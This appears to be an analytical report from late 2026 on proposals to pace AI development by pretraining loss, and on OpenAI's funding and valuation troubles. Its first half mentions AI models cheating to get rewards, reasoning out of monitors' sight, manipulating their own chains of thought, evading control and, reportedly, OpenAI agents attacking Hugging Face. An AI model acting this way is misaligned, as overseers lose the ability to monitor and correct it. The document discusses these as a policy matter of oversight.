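A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn those probabilities into a score. For each token in a test text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then take the negative natural logarithm. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

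log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.73. The perplexity is therefore about 2.07, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

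OpenAI's published scores are log-perplexities, although people often call them perplexities. All of them are below 1, which is the lowest possible perplexity and the score of a model that predicts every token with certainty.

Companies measure the score after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To predict the last line of a program, for example, a model may have to work out what the program is for. Pachocki thinks most other AI methods draw on the intelligence a model acquires at this stage.

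OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used its internal code as the test text and kept that code out of training, so that a model cannot score well by remembering it. Testing on code makes sense for a company worried about AI that improves AI, but it reveals less about a model's grasp of medicine or its ability to persuade people.

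### Four years of scores

The log-perplexities in the table come from Pachocki's essay, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other numbers are calculated using the formulas above, and the probability is a geometric mean.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
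| about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% | Newest models score lower than this |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | "Further transformative capabilities" expected |

These small differences add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text a probability almost ten billion times higher than a model at 0.99 does. Much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is also easy to predict, so a slight change in the average can come from a large improvement on the difficult parts.

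The pace of improvement attracted more attention than the scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

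This may explain why Pachocki wanted an agreement soon. He wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as early as 2027. In a December interview with MIT Technology Review, he said breakthroughs could come within months, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

The trend covers less than a year, however, and earlier progress was slow and uneven. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, OpenAI's scores barely moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4.

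Part of that plateau could come from how OpenAI measures. It changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the scores may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 240 for both. The log-perplexity is 0.80 if the tokenizer divides the file into 300 tokens, but 0.96 if it divides the file into 250 longer ones. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to use longer tokens, so without a correction OpenAI's later models would look worse than they were.

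Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small. A tokenizer change in 2024 is also very unlikely to explain an acceleration in 2026.

Even if the scores were perfect, choosing a limit would be hard. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI knows only in hindsight that major results in mathematics came at around 0.76, and it has no way to know in advance whether the ability to escape human control comes at 0.70 or 0.65, or whether some model already has it.

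### Gains that the score misses

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The figures in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

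| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

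Pachocki had already acknowledged this problem and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures count mainly against a limit on perplexity alone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) analysed a simple limit of that kind for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They concluded that a halt to lower-perplexity models would be incomplete but still helpful. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on pretraining could fail to prevent what worries Pachocki most.

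Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained with rewards can learn to get them by cheating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

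But better pretraining can make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Pachocki had seen the same thing at OpenAI. This is a reason to limit pretraining that Kaplan's capability figures don't address. Of two equally capable models, the one with weaker pretraining probably has to do more of its thinking where people can read it.

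### Comparing scores and cheating on them

Each company tests its models on its own code, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are not comparable. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Comparing slopes would show which company is improving faster, but not which has the better model or whether both have reached a common limit.

Larsen and his co-authors think this is fairly easy to solve, because a third party could put together a shared test text. Alternatively, each company could promise not to go below its own current score, which would require no comparison. But that would also fix the companies' relative positions in pretraining, so any company that was behind would have good reason to refuse.

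Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies normally try to lower their models' perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that could be highly capable but can never produce the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too.

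A company could also do this less obviously. If a model moved a tenth of every correct token's probability to nonsense, its log-perplexity would rise by 0.105 (−ln 0.9). A model at 0.76 would then appear to score about 0.87, close to GPT-4.5, and its developer could undo the change later. Kaplan thinks companies could avoid a limit in such ways at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving a model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and his co-authors expect people would notice flagrant cheating, but they are less sure about ambiguous cases, such as a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once for legitimate reasons. An auditor would need deep access to a company's most valuable secrets to distinguish such a change from cheating, and Pachocki doesn't specify who would judge.

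Research would also continue while a limit was in force. Companies would discover better training methods without using them, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. For example, if methods kept improving at the 2026 rate during a one-year limit at 0.76, the next model might go straight to about 0.60, well past the range in which OpenAI expects transformative capabilities. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore prefer a limit on research into new methods as well, but they think the delay would be worthwhile even without one, especially if companies lifted the limit gradually.

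### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan wants companies to track more than loss, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's proposal for the period after a new model finishes training. The Rupture Brief reports that his post, unlike OpenAI's essay, also mentions outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

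These measures are closer to the danger than perplexity is, because a model that can evade its monitors is a problem whatever its loss. But they are less precise. Pachocki objects that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and that companies can game them, according to Newsroom America. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would involve even more judgement. Using several measures would make cheating harder if companies had to stay within every limit rather than an average of them.

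Amodei welcomed OpenAI's publication as a step towards a common measure, and Anthropic plans to share more data with OpenAI and others. Despite Kaplan's objections, both companies want developers to slow down at certain points and want to measure when those points have been reached, though neither has named a number at which it would stop.

### Do limits suit companies that have fallen behind?

When Pachocki made his proposal, OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic, far larger losses and much less new money. A limit on the size of the next step in pretraining would make Anthropic's extra money less valuable and might spare OpenAI from matching Anthropic's spending.

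Meta, whose models trailed those of the leading companies, had a similar interest. Wang's essay, like Pachocki's, was about keeping AI under control. He cited the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, but not Anthropic's IPO. A sceptic could reply that a company trying to hold back a richer rival would be unlikely to mention the rival's money.

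The proposal would be a strange way to help OpenAI, though. Its pretraining had just begun to improve much faster than before, so a limit would interrupt a recent success. Newer models had also helped its sales, and investors were paying a high price because they expected more growth. OpenAI would still have to pay for the data centres it had ordered, while Anthropic could spend its new money on reinforcement learning, serving customers or lower prices.

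Pachocki's record is better evidence than these guesses about who would gain. On 6 September, more than ten weeks before Anthropic listed, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

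He gave detailed technical reasons, none of which depended on Anthropic's valuation. OpenAI relied on reading its models' chains of thought, but this was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI had to train those messages directly, which could also teach a model to tidy up its reasoning. Models were also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it out.

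The early date alone does not settle the matter, since Anthropic had announced its draft S-1 in June and Pachocki must have known that a listing was likely. His request was also in tension with what OpenAI was doing. On the day he published the essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this didn't make faster research the right choice for everyone collectively.

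Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief points out that they named no outside body that had verified this. If their account is accurate, OpenAI slowed down just as it was preparing to ask investors for up to $30 billion, which is hard to explain as a tactic against Anthropic's IPO. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to pause, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

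Anthropic had the most to lose from a slowdown, but Amodei had also called for an industry-wide one in September, when the company led in revenue and was about to raise a record sum. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay in his own. A leader can also benefit from a freeze by keeping its lead, so Amodei's support doesn't prove that either man is disinterested. It does make it harder to dismiss the idea as a complaint from companies that are losing.

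On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

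Anthropic's IPO may have made a limit on AI development more attractive to OpenAI's managers, but the campaign for a limit began before the IPO, for reasons both companies shared. The 2026 acceleration in pretraining, the summer's security incidents and the White House Accord all explain Pachocki's November proposal better than the IPO does.

### What stands in the way of an agreement

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that his biggest concern was an AI arms race. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, he said that AI companies genuinely wanted to slow down, but that a company that slowed down alone might hand control of the technology's future to whoever kept going.

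How hard this is to solve depends on what the companies want. If each would be willing to slow down provided the others did, they mainly need reassurance, which a good shared measurement could provide. But if a company would prefer to keep going while the others waited, it would be tempted to break any agreement, and the measurement would have to be backed by a penalty. Pachocki's description suggests that the companies need only reassurance. Anthropic's listing could make that less true over time because it has given the company far more money to race with, although outside shareholders have little power to make it race.

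The November proposal offers little reassurance yet. Each company would calculate its own score on private code, and competitors would have to trust the result. The auditors and public agencies that Pachocki suggested in September would help, but no one has given them that job yet. Any agreement among American companies would also leave out developers abroad, and Pachocki accepts that international cooperation is necessary.

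Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. To a customer, an agreement to delay better products can look much like an agreement to raise prices.

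The subscribers will probably struggle to win if public statements are their only evidence. US law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show that they agreed. But a signed promise to observe common limits would supply the missing evidence. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, holding that competitors could not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

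Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies could lower the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea roughly this way, with each company adopting its own limits and committing not to cross them. A company that sets and publishes its own limit has made no agreement with anyone, but it can also abandon the limit whenever it likes, which leaves its competitors with the same fear as before.

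## December 2026: OpenAI's unfilled funding round and the prospect of a lower valuation

At the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI was still trying to raise the last part of the $20 billion it had hoped for, and its revenue had stopped growing. Some investors thought it might have to go public below $1.25 trillion, the valuation in its unfinished round. They could compare that valuation with Anthropic's share price, although the result varies a great deal with the date and with how OpenAI counts its sales.

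### What investors complained about

On 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit after securing about $11 billion in a first close. The report, relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), drew on six people familiar with the round. In mid-November, CNBC had reported a higher total of $15 billion, perhaps because it counted money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Based on these figures, OpenAI was between $5 billion and $9 billion short of its $20 billion target.

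The paper expected the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Coatue, SoftBank and the venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz to invest. Several of them had already invested in March, when OpenAI had more than 25 large backers and Friar, its finance chief, called the round oversubscribed, according to The Week's *Is ChatGPT’s AI crown slipping?* (2026). This time, a financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. That account is hard to reconcile with Dina's sources, who had called the round "opportunistic" in October.

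Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, writes that some backers were also annoyed when OpenAI presented the cut in its valuation as a benefit. A lower price benefits new investors, but many of the investors OpenAI was asking for money already owned its shares, which the cut made worth less than they would have been at $1.4 trillion. Critics also questioned OpenAI's ambiguous annualized figures and its non-binding spending commitments.

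The main objection was to the price. An investor in both companies said of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). OpenAI's $1.25 trillion was 17% below the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic had listed. The Financial Times put Anthropic's current value at $1.4 trillion, which makes the gap look even smaller, but that figure cannot be fully diluted, because Anthropic's shares had risen by about 27% since the IPO. Counted the same way as the $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion on 30 November, so OpenAI's price was already a third lower.

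### Was OpenAI the "biggest loser" from the IPO?

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an investor in both companies who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO". This is the most direct evidence so far that the listing hurt OpenAI, because it comes from someone who could choose between the two. But it is one anonymous opinion, and the Financial Times gives the odd explanation that Anthropic's IPO hurt OpenAI by going less well than people had hoped.

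In October, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was well over a third below the $2 trillion that Anthropic's backers were talking about. When Anthropic priced its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the gap shrank to 17%, and OpenAI looked expensive because nothing about it had improved. That could well have put off an investor in mid-November, but the effect should have faded as Anthropic's shares recovered. They passed $110 on 1 December, and at that price OpenAI's valuation was again 37% below Anthropic's.

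Anthropic's listing also cannot explain why OpenAI had cut its target in October. Altman had ruled out a 2026 IPO for OpenAI in September, before Anthropic listed, so Kitson's further claim that Anthropic's IPO caused OpenAI to postpone its own gets the order wrong. By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

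The November fall in AI shares is another possible cause. Landymore reports that one investor told the Financial Times the "air has come out of the bubble". Investors who agreed had a reason to avoid OpenAI regardless of Anthropic's IPO.

### Two months without growth

On the evening of 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before. That was about 20% below the company's internal target, which must have been around $62 billion. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than expected in October and November.

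The Journal's sources blamed the slowdown on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred an Anthropic model for coding, though he admired GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in November, so it can explain only part of the slowdown, which began in October. Most of the two months also came before Anthropic's shares began to trade, and Forlini doesn't connect the slowdown with the IPO.

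OpenAI's annualized revenue is a particularly uncertain figure. The company adds its earnings from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

OpenAI's next quarterly results may still look good. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than the $10 billion OpenAI took in from July to September. It is also close to the nearly $13 billion that OpenAI had forecast to investors for the fourth quarter, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI could therefore meet that forecast and report quarterly growth, even if it missed its internal target by a wide margin and its revenue had stopped growing by October. Investors would need the monthly figures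 to see that growth had stopped.

In response to the Journal's report, OpenAI told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it was developing cybersecurity products. It had already told the Financial Times that annualized revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. The growth rate covers the months before the slowdown.

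### The "down-round trap"

On 4 December, Fortune published a guest commentary by Pejic, who writes books about finance and technology and is not one of the magazine's reporters. He argued that Anthropic's IPO had caught OpenAI in a "down-round trap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models cost so much to build that better access to money usually produces better models.
2. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, and OpenAI cannot until it lists.
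3. Anthropic's IPO succeeded without setting off a wild, lasting rally. Such a rally would have suggested that investors were ready to buy shares in an even riskier AI company. Instead, they have a cautious price to use as a reference.
4. OpenAI compares badly with Anthropic. In the third quarter it grew at a similar rate, but it had less revenue and far larger losses. Nobody would choose its shares over Anthropic's without a very heavy discount.
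5. An OpenAI IPO would therefore come nowhere near $1.25 trillion. It would bring in comparatively little cash and damage the company's story about its future. But staying private means relying on investors who have become reluctant.

By the time the article appeared, the Journal's report had strengthened the fourth step by showing that OpenAI was no longer growing as fast as it had in the third quarter. The third step had become weaker because Anthropic's shares were trading well above their offer price. Forlini put the gain at 45% on 4 December and thought it could be a good sign for an OpenAI listing if the company fixed its problems.

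### What Anthropic's price implies for OpenAI

The fifth step depends on a number that Pejic doesn't calculate. Applying Anthropic's revenue multiple to OpenAI gives a simple estimate. Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue was $40 billion, so at the same multiple it would be worth about $880 billion, 30% less than its autumn price.

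However, the two companies count partner sales differently. OpenAI's $40 billion becomes $56 billion if it is raised in the same proportion as in the September restatement that Mills explained. The table applies Anthropic's multiple to both figures at three share prices, using Anthropic's fully diluted valuation.

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Revenue multiple | OpenAI, own method ($40bn) | OpenAI, Anthropic's method ($56bn) |
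|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (IPO) | $1.50tn | 22 | $0.88tn | $1.24tn |
| $110 (1 December) | $1.99tn | 29 | $1.17tn | $1.64tn |
| $120 (4 December) | $2.17tn | 32 | $1.28tn | $1.79tn |

At Anthropic's IPO price, the accounting difference alone raises OpenAI's implied valuation from $880 billion to almost exactly the $1.25 trillion it was asking for. Anthropic's share price matters just as much. OpenAI's own figures would have implied a valuation of about $810 billion at Anthropic's low on 24 November and $1.28 trillion ten days later, though the only important news about OpenAI in between was bad. OpenAI does not plan to list for months, and nobody knows what Anthropic's shares will cost by then.

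All these estimates assume that a dollar of OpenAI's sales is worth as much as a dollar of Anthropic's. It should be worth less, because OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. Under the most favourable assumptions in the table, investors could reach $1.25 trillion while valuing each dollar of OpenAI's sales 30% below Anthropic's, but under the least favourable they would have to value it about 40% above, which is implausible.

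OpenAI's own forecasts provide one way to estimate the discount. In a July presentation, the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it generated between 2026 and 2030, according to Dina. About $230 billion of that remains after this year's spending. Suppose an investor expects OpenAI to eventually be as profitable as Anthropic, but only after spending this money, and simply subtracts it. With partner sales counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI would be worth about $1 trillion based on Anthropic's IPO price and nearly $1.6 trillion based on a price of $120 a share. The first figure is the minimum Altman set in June.

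A listing below $1.25 trillion is therefore plausible, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might happen unless sentiment improved. Pejic makes the stronger claim that OpenAI would come nowhere near that figure. That would require Anthropic's shares to fall back, investors to ignore the accounting difference, or OpenAI's revenue to stay flat, in which case investors would value it at a lower multiple than a fast-growing company.

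### Who would lose money

If OpenAI listed at $880 billion, investors who bought in the autumn would lose about 30% on paper. Those who invested at $852 billion in March would roughly break even, and earlier investors would still have large gains. Autumn investors had put in $15 billion by mid-November, for about 1.2% of OpenAI, so their combined loss would be around $4.5 billion. Employees who had received shares at the autumn price would lose too.

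A valuation below $852 billion would also hurt the March investors, who had committed $122 billion for about 14% of OpenAI. They include some of the company's most important suppliers.

Price protection could pass some of these losses to other shareholders, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's investors have it. Dina, Faisal and Kitson don't mention any such clause in their accounts of the round. Protecting the autumn investors would take little from other shareholders. After a listing at $880 billion, even a full ratchet would give the autumn investors only about 42% more shares, or roughly another 0.5% of OpenAI. Protecting the March investors could take more. If all of them had a full ratchet and OpenAI listed at $700 billion, they would be entitled to about another 3%.

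Preferred shares can also complicate an IPO, because they often convert into ordinary shares automatically only if the IPO price is above an agreed minimum. If OpenAI has promised its investors such a minimum, it may need their consent to list at a lower price.

Companies have survived lower valuations before. The payments company Square went public in 2015 at a valuation of $2.9 billion, less than half the $6 billion at which its last private investors had valued it. A ratchet clause compensated those investors with about $93 million in extra shares. Square's shares rose 45% on the first day of trading.

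Pejic's worry that a low valuation would leave OpenAI with little cash is also overstated, because a company can make up for a lower share price by selling more shares. To raise $60 billion, the amount it had discussed for an IPO in 2025, OpenAI would have to sell 6.4% of itself at a valuation of $880 billion before the new money, compared with 4.6% at $1.25 trillion. Existing shareholders would prefer the higher valuation, but the difference is less than two percentage points. Going public could also release Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

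The harder tasks would be finding buyers for $60 billion of shares, when $20 billion had been difficult to sell, and persuading Altman to accept a valuation he had already rejected.

### How long OpenAI can wait

OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026, after burning $8 billion in 2025. 杨 attributes most of the increase to contracts for computing power and to hardware, including a custom AI chip codenamed Jalapeno and a consumer device.

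Spending also sped up during the year. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion from January to March, which leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months, or an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter.

OpenAI still had plenty of money. 杨 puts its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $14 billion a quarter, $100 billion would last almost two years, and the $5–9 billion missing from the funding round would pay for one or two months. Investors' reluctance is a bad sign for OpenAI's valuation, but it does not threaten the company's survival in the short term or force it to list in early 2027.

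The longer-term forecasts are less favorable. If OpenAI burns a combined $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, and $278 billion in total by the end of 2030, it will need $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. This estimate is rough because the total comes from a July forecast and the yearly figures from December. Even after using everything it has, OpenAI would have to raise well over $100 billion.

### Growing out of the problem

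OpenAI's best way to avoid a lower valuation would be to meet its revenue forecast. It told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion it expected for 2026. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be only 12 times the forecast 2027 revenue.

To get there from November's roughly $4.2 billion a month, OpenAI would have to grow by around 11% every month from January. By December 2027 it would be taking in more than $14 billion a month. Growth of 11% a month is about 37% a quarter, which is slower than OpenAI grew in the third quarter of 2026 but much faster than it grew in October and November.

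OpenAI's forecasting record is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that OpenAI missed its internal revenue and user targets in the first quarter of 2026. But its latest full-year revenue forecast is about 16% higher than its previous one, according to 杨.

OpenAI's 2027 forecast of $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash burn implies spending of roughly $145 billion. If OpenAI spent that much while revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would burn $95 billion in a year, nearly all of the $100 billion in cash it had in September. It would probably burn less than that, since serving fewer customers costs less and the company could cancel projects. But how long its cash would last still depends heavily on growth returning.

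A listing in the first half of 2027 would leave OpenAI little time to show that growth has returned, because investors would see accounts up to March at the latest. If revenue had started growing by 11% a month in January, first-quarter revenue would be about $15.5 billion. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would then be 20 times annualized revenue, slightly below Anthropic's multiple at its IPO. If growth had not resumed, investors would see two flat quarters, and OpenAI would do better to wait.

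### Borrowing and suppliers' money

Borrowing would let OpenAI raise money without setting a new share price. However, no major agency has given it a credit rating, which makes loans expensive, according to Dina. If OpenAI borrowed the $40 billion it expected to burn in 2027 at 9%, the rate Broadcom had offered Anthropic, interest would cost $3.6 billion a year. A lender would also want security, such as chips or data centres, and if OpenAI failed, the lender would have to be repaid before shareholders received anything.

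Other companies already do much of the borrowing for OpenAI. Oracle, for example, can borrow to build a data centre and charge OpenAI for using it once it opens, so OpenAI doesn't have to pay for construction or sell shares to fund it. OpenAI's data-centre and chip partners had taken on about $96 billion of debt by late 2025, according to *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025), which draws on a Financial Times analysis.

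But OpenAI has to pay eventually. In January 2026, bankers estimated that it would be $20 billion short that year as payments to Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave came due, according to IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026). The bankers were competing for OpenAI's business, so they had reason to emphasise its need for money. The March round more than covered the gap, but the later bills are far larger. From 2027, OpenAI owes Oracle $60 billion a year, which is more than its current annualized revenue and over half its latest revenue forecast for 2027. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion by 2030.

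OpenAI's suppliers can give it more time only if their own investors allow it. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, which has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and The Information reported that Microsoft's shareholders had become worried about depending so heavily on one customer. On 4 December, after the Journal's report on OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, although its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also unsettled investors. If bad news about OpenAI makes it harder for its suppliers to raise money, they are less able to help OpenAI when it needs them.

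OpenAI could also spend less. When the company was having trouble financing its hardware plans, Digital Today reported that its options included deploying fewer chips, finding new investors and changing the financing. OpenAI could drop, without penalty, the non-binding commitments that annoyed some of its backers. But cuts to computing power could slow the research and product launches it needs for its revenue to triple. The Decoder reported that the scale of data-centre spending had already caused tension between Altman and Friar in the spring, when they also disagreed about the timing of an IPO.

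## December 2026: whether the frontier is now a race between Anthropic and Google

In the commentary that described OpenAI's "down-round trap", Pejic also argued that Anthropic's IPO had reduced the frontier from three companies to two, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had weaker finances than either of them, but it was still ahead of Google on most recent measures of customers and users.

### The argument for two companies

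Pejic starts with money, which he thinks often translates "linearly" into better models. Google has a profitable business, designs its own AI chips (TPUs), runs a cloud service, and can offer its Gemini models through search, smartphones and office software. OpenAI has little of this and, unlike Anthropic, cannot yet sell shares to the public. He adds that OpenAI made a mistake by pursuing consumers before businesses.

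Anthropic lacks most of Google's assets too. It rents most of its computing power from large cloud companies, as 中财网's *Anthropic IPO后AI赛道变双雄争霸* (2026) notes in its summary, and it reaches many customers through the same companies. So a company doesn't need to own chips and a cloud to stay at the frontier. The summary contrasts Anthropic's renting with OpenAI's direct purchases of chips and servers, but OpenAI also rents on a huge scale, from Oracle and Microsoft among others.

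The two supposed finalists are also close business partners, since Google owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude and rents Anthropic computing power.

### How far money buys better models

"Linearly" is too strong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues measured how a model's loss, or log-perplexity, falls as its developer uses more computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* they found roughly this relationship, provided the developer also increases the model's size and training data suitably:

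loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Each further fall of 11% takes another tenfold increase, so the second takes a hundred times the original computing power. Better methods can reduce the computing power needed, though, and a small fall in loss can bring valuable new abilities.

Raising and spending more money didn't guarantee a lead in 2026 either. OpenAI's March round was nearly twice the size of Anthropic's in May, and OpenAI burned far more cash, yet Anthropic overtook it in sales in the second quarter. A frontier developer that runs out of money will fall behind, but OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September and was not close to running out.

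### The latest models

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table compares them on four tests. Google appears only once, with Gemini 4 Neon.

| Test, with date of results in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
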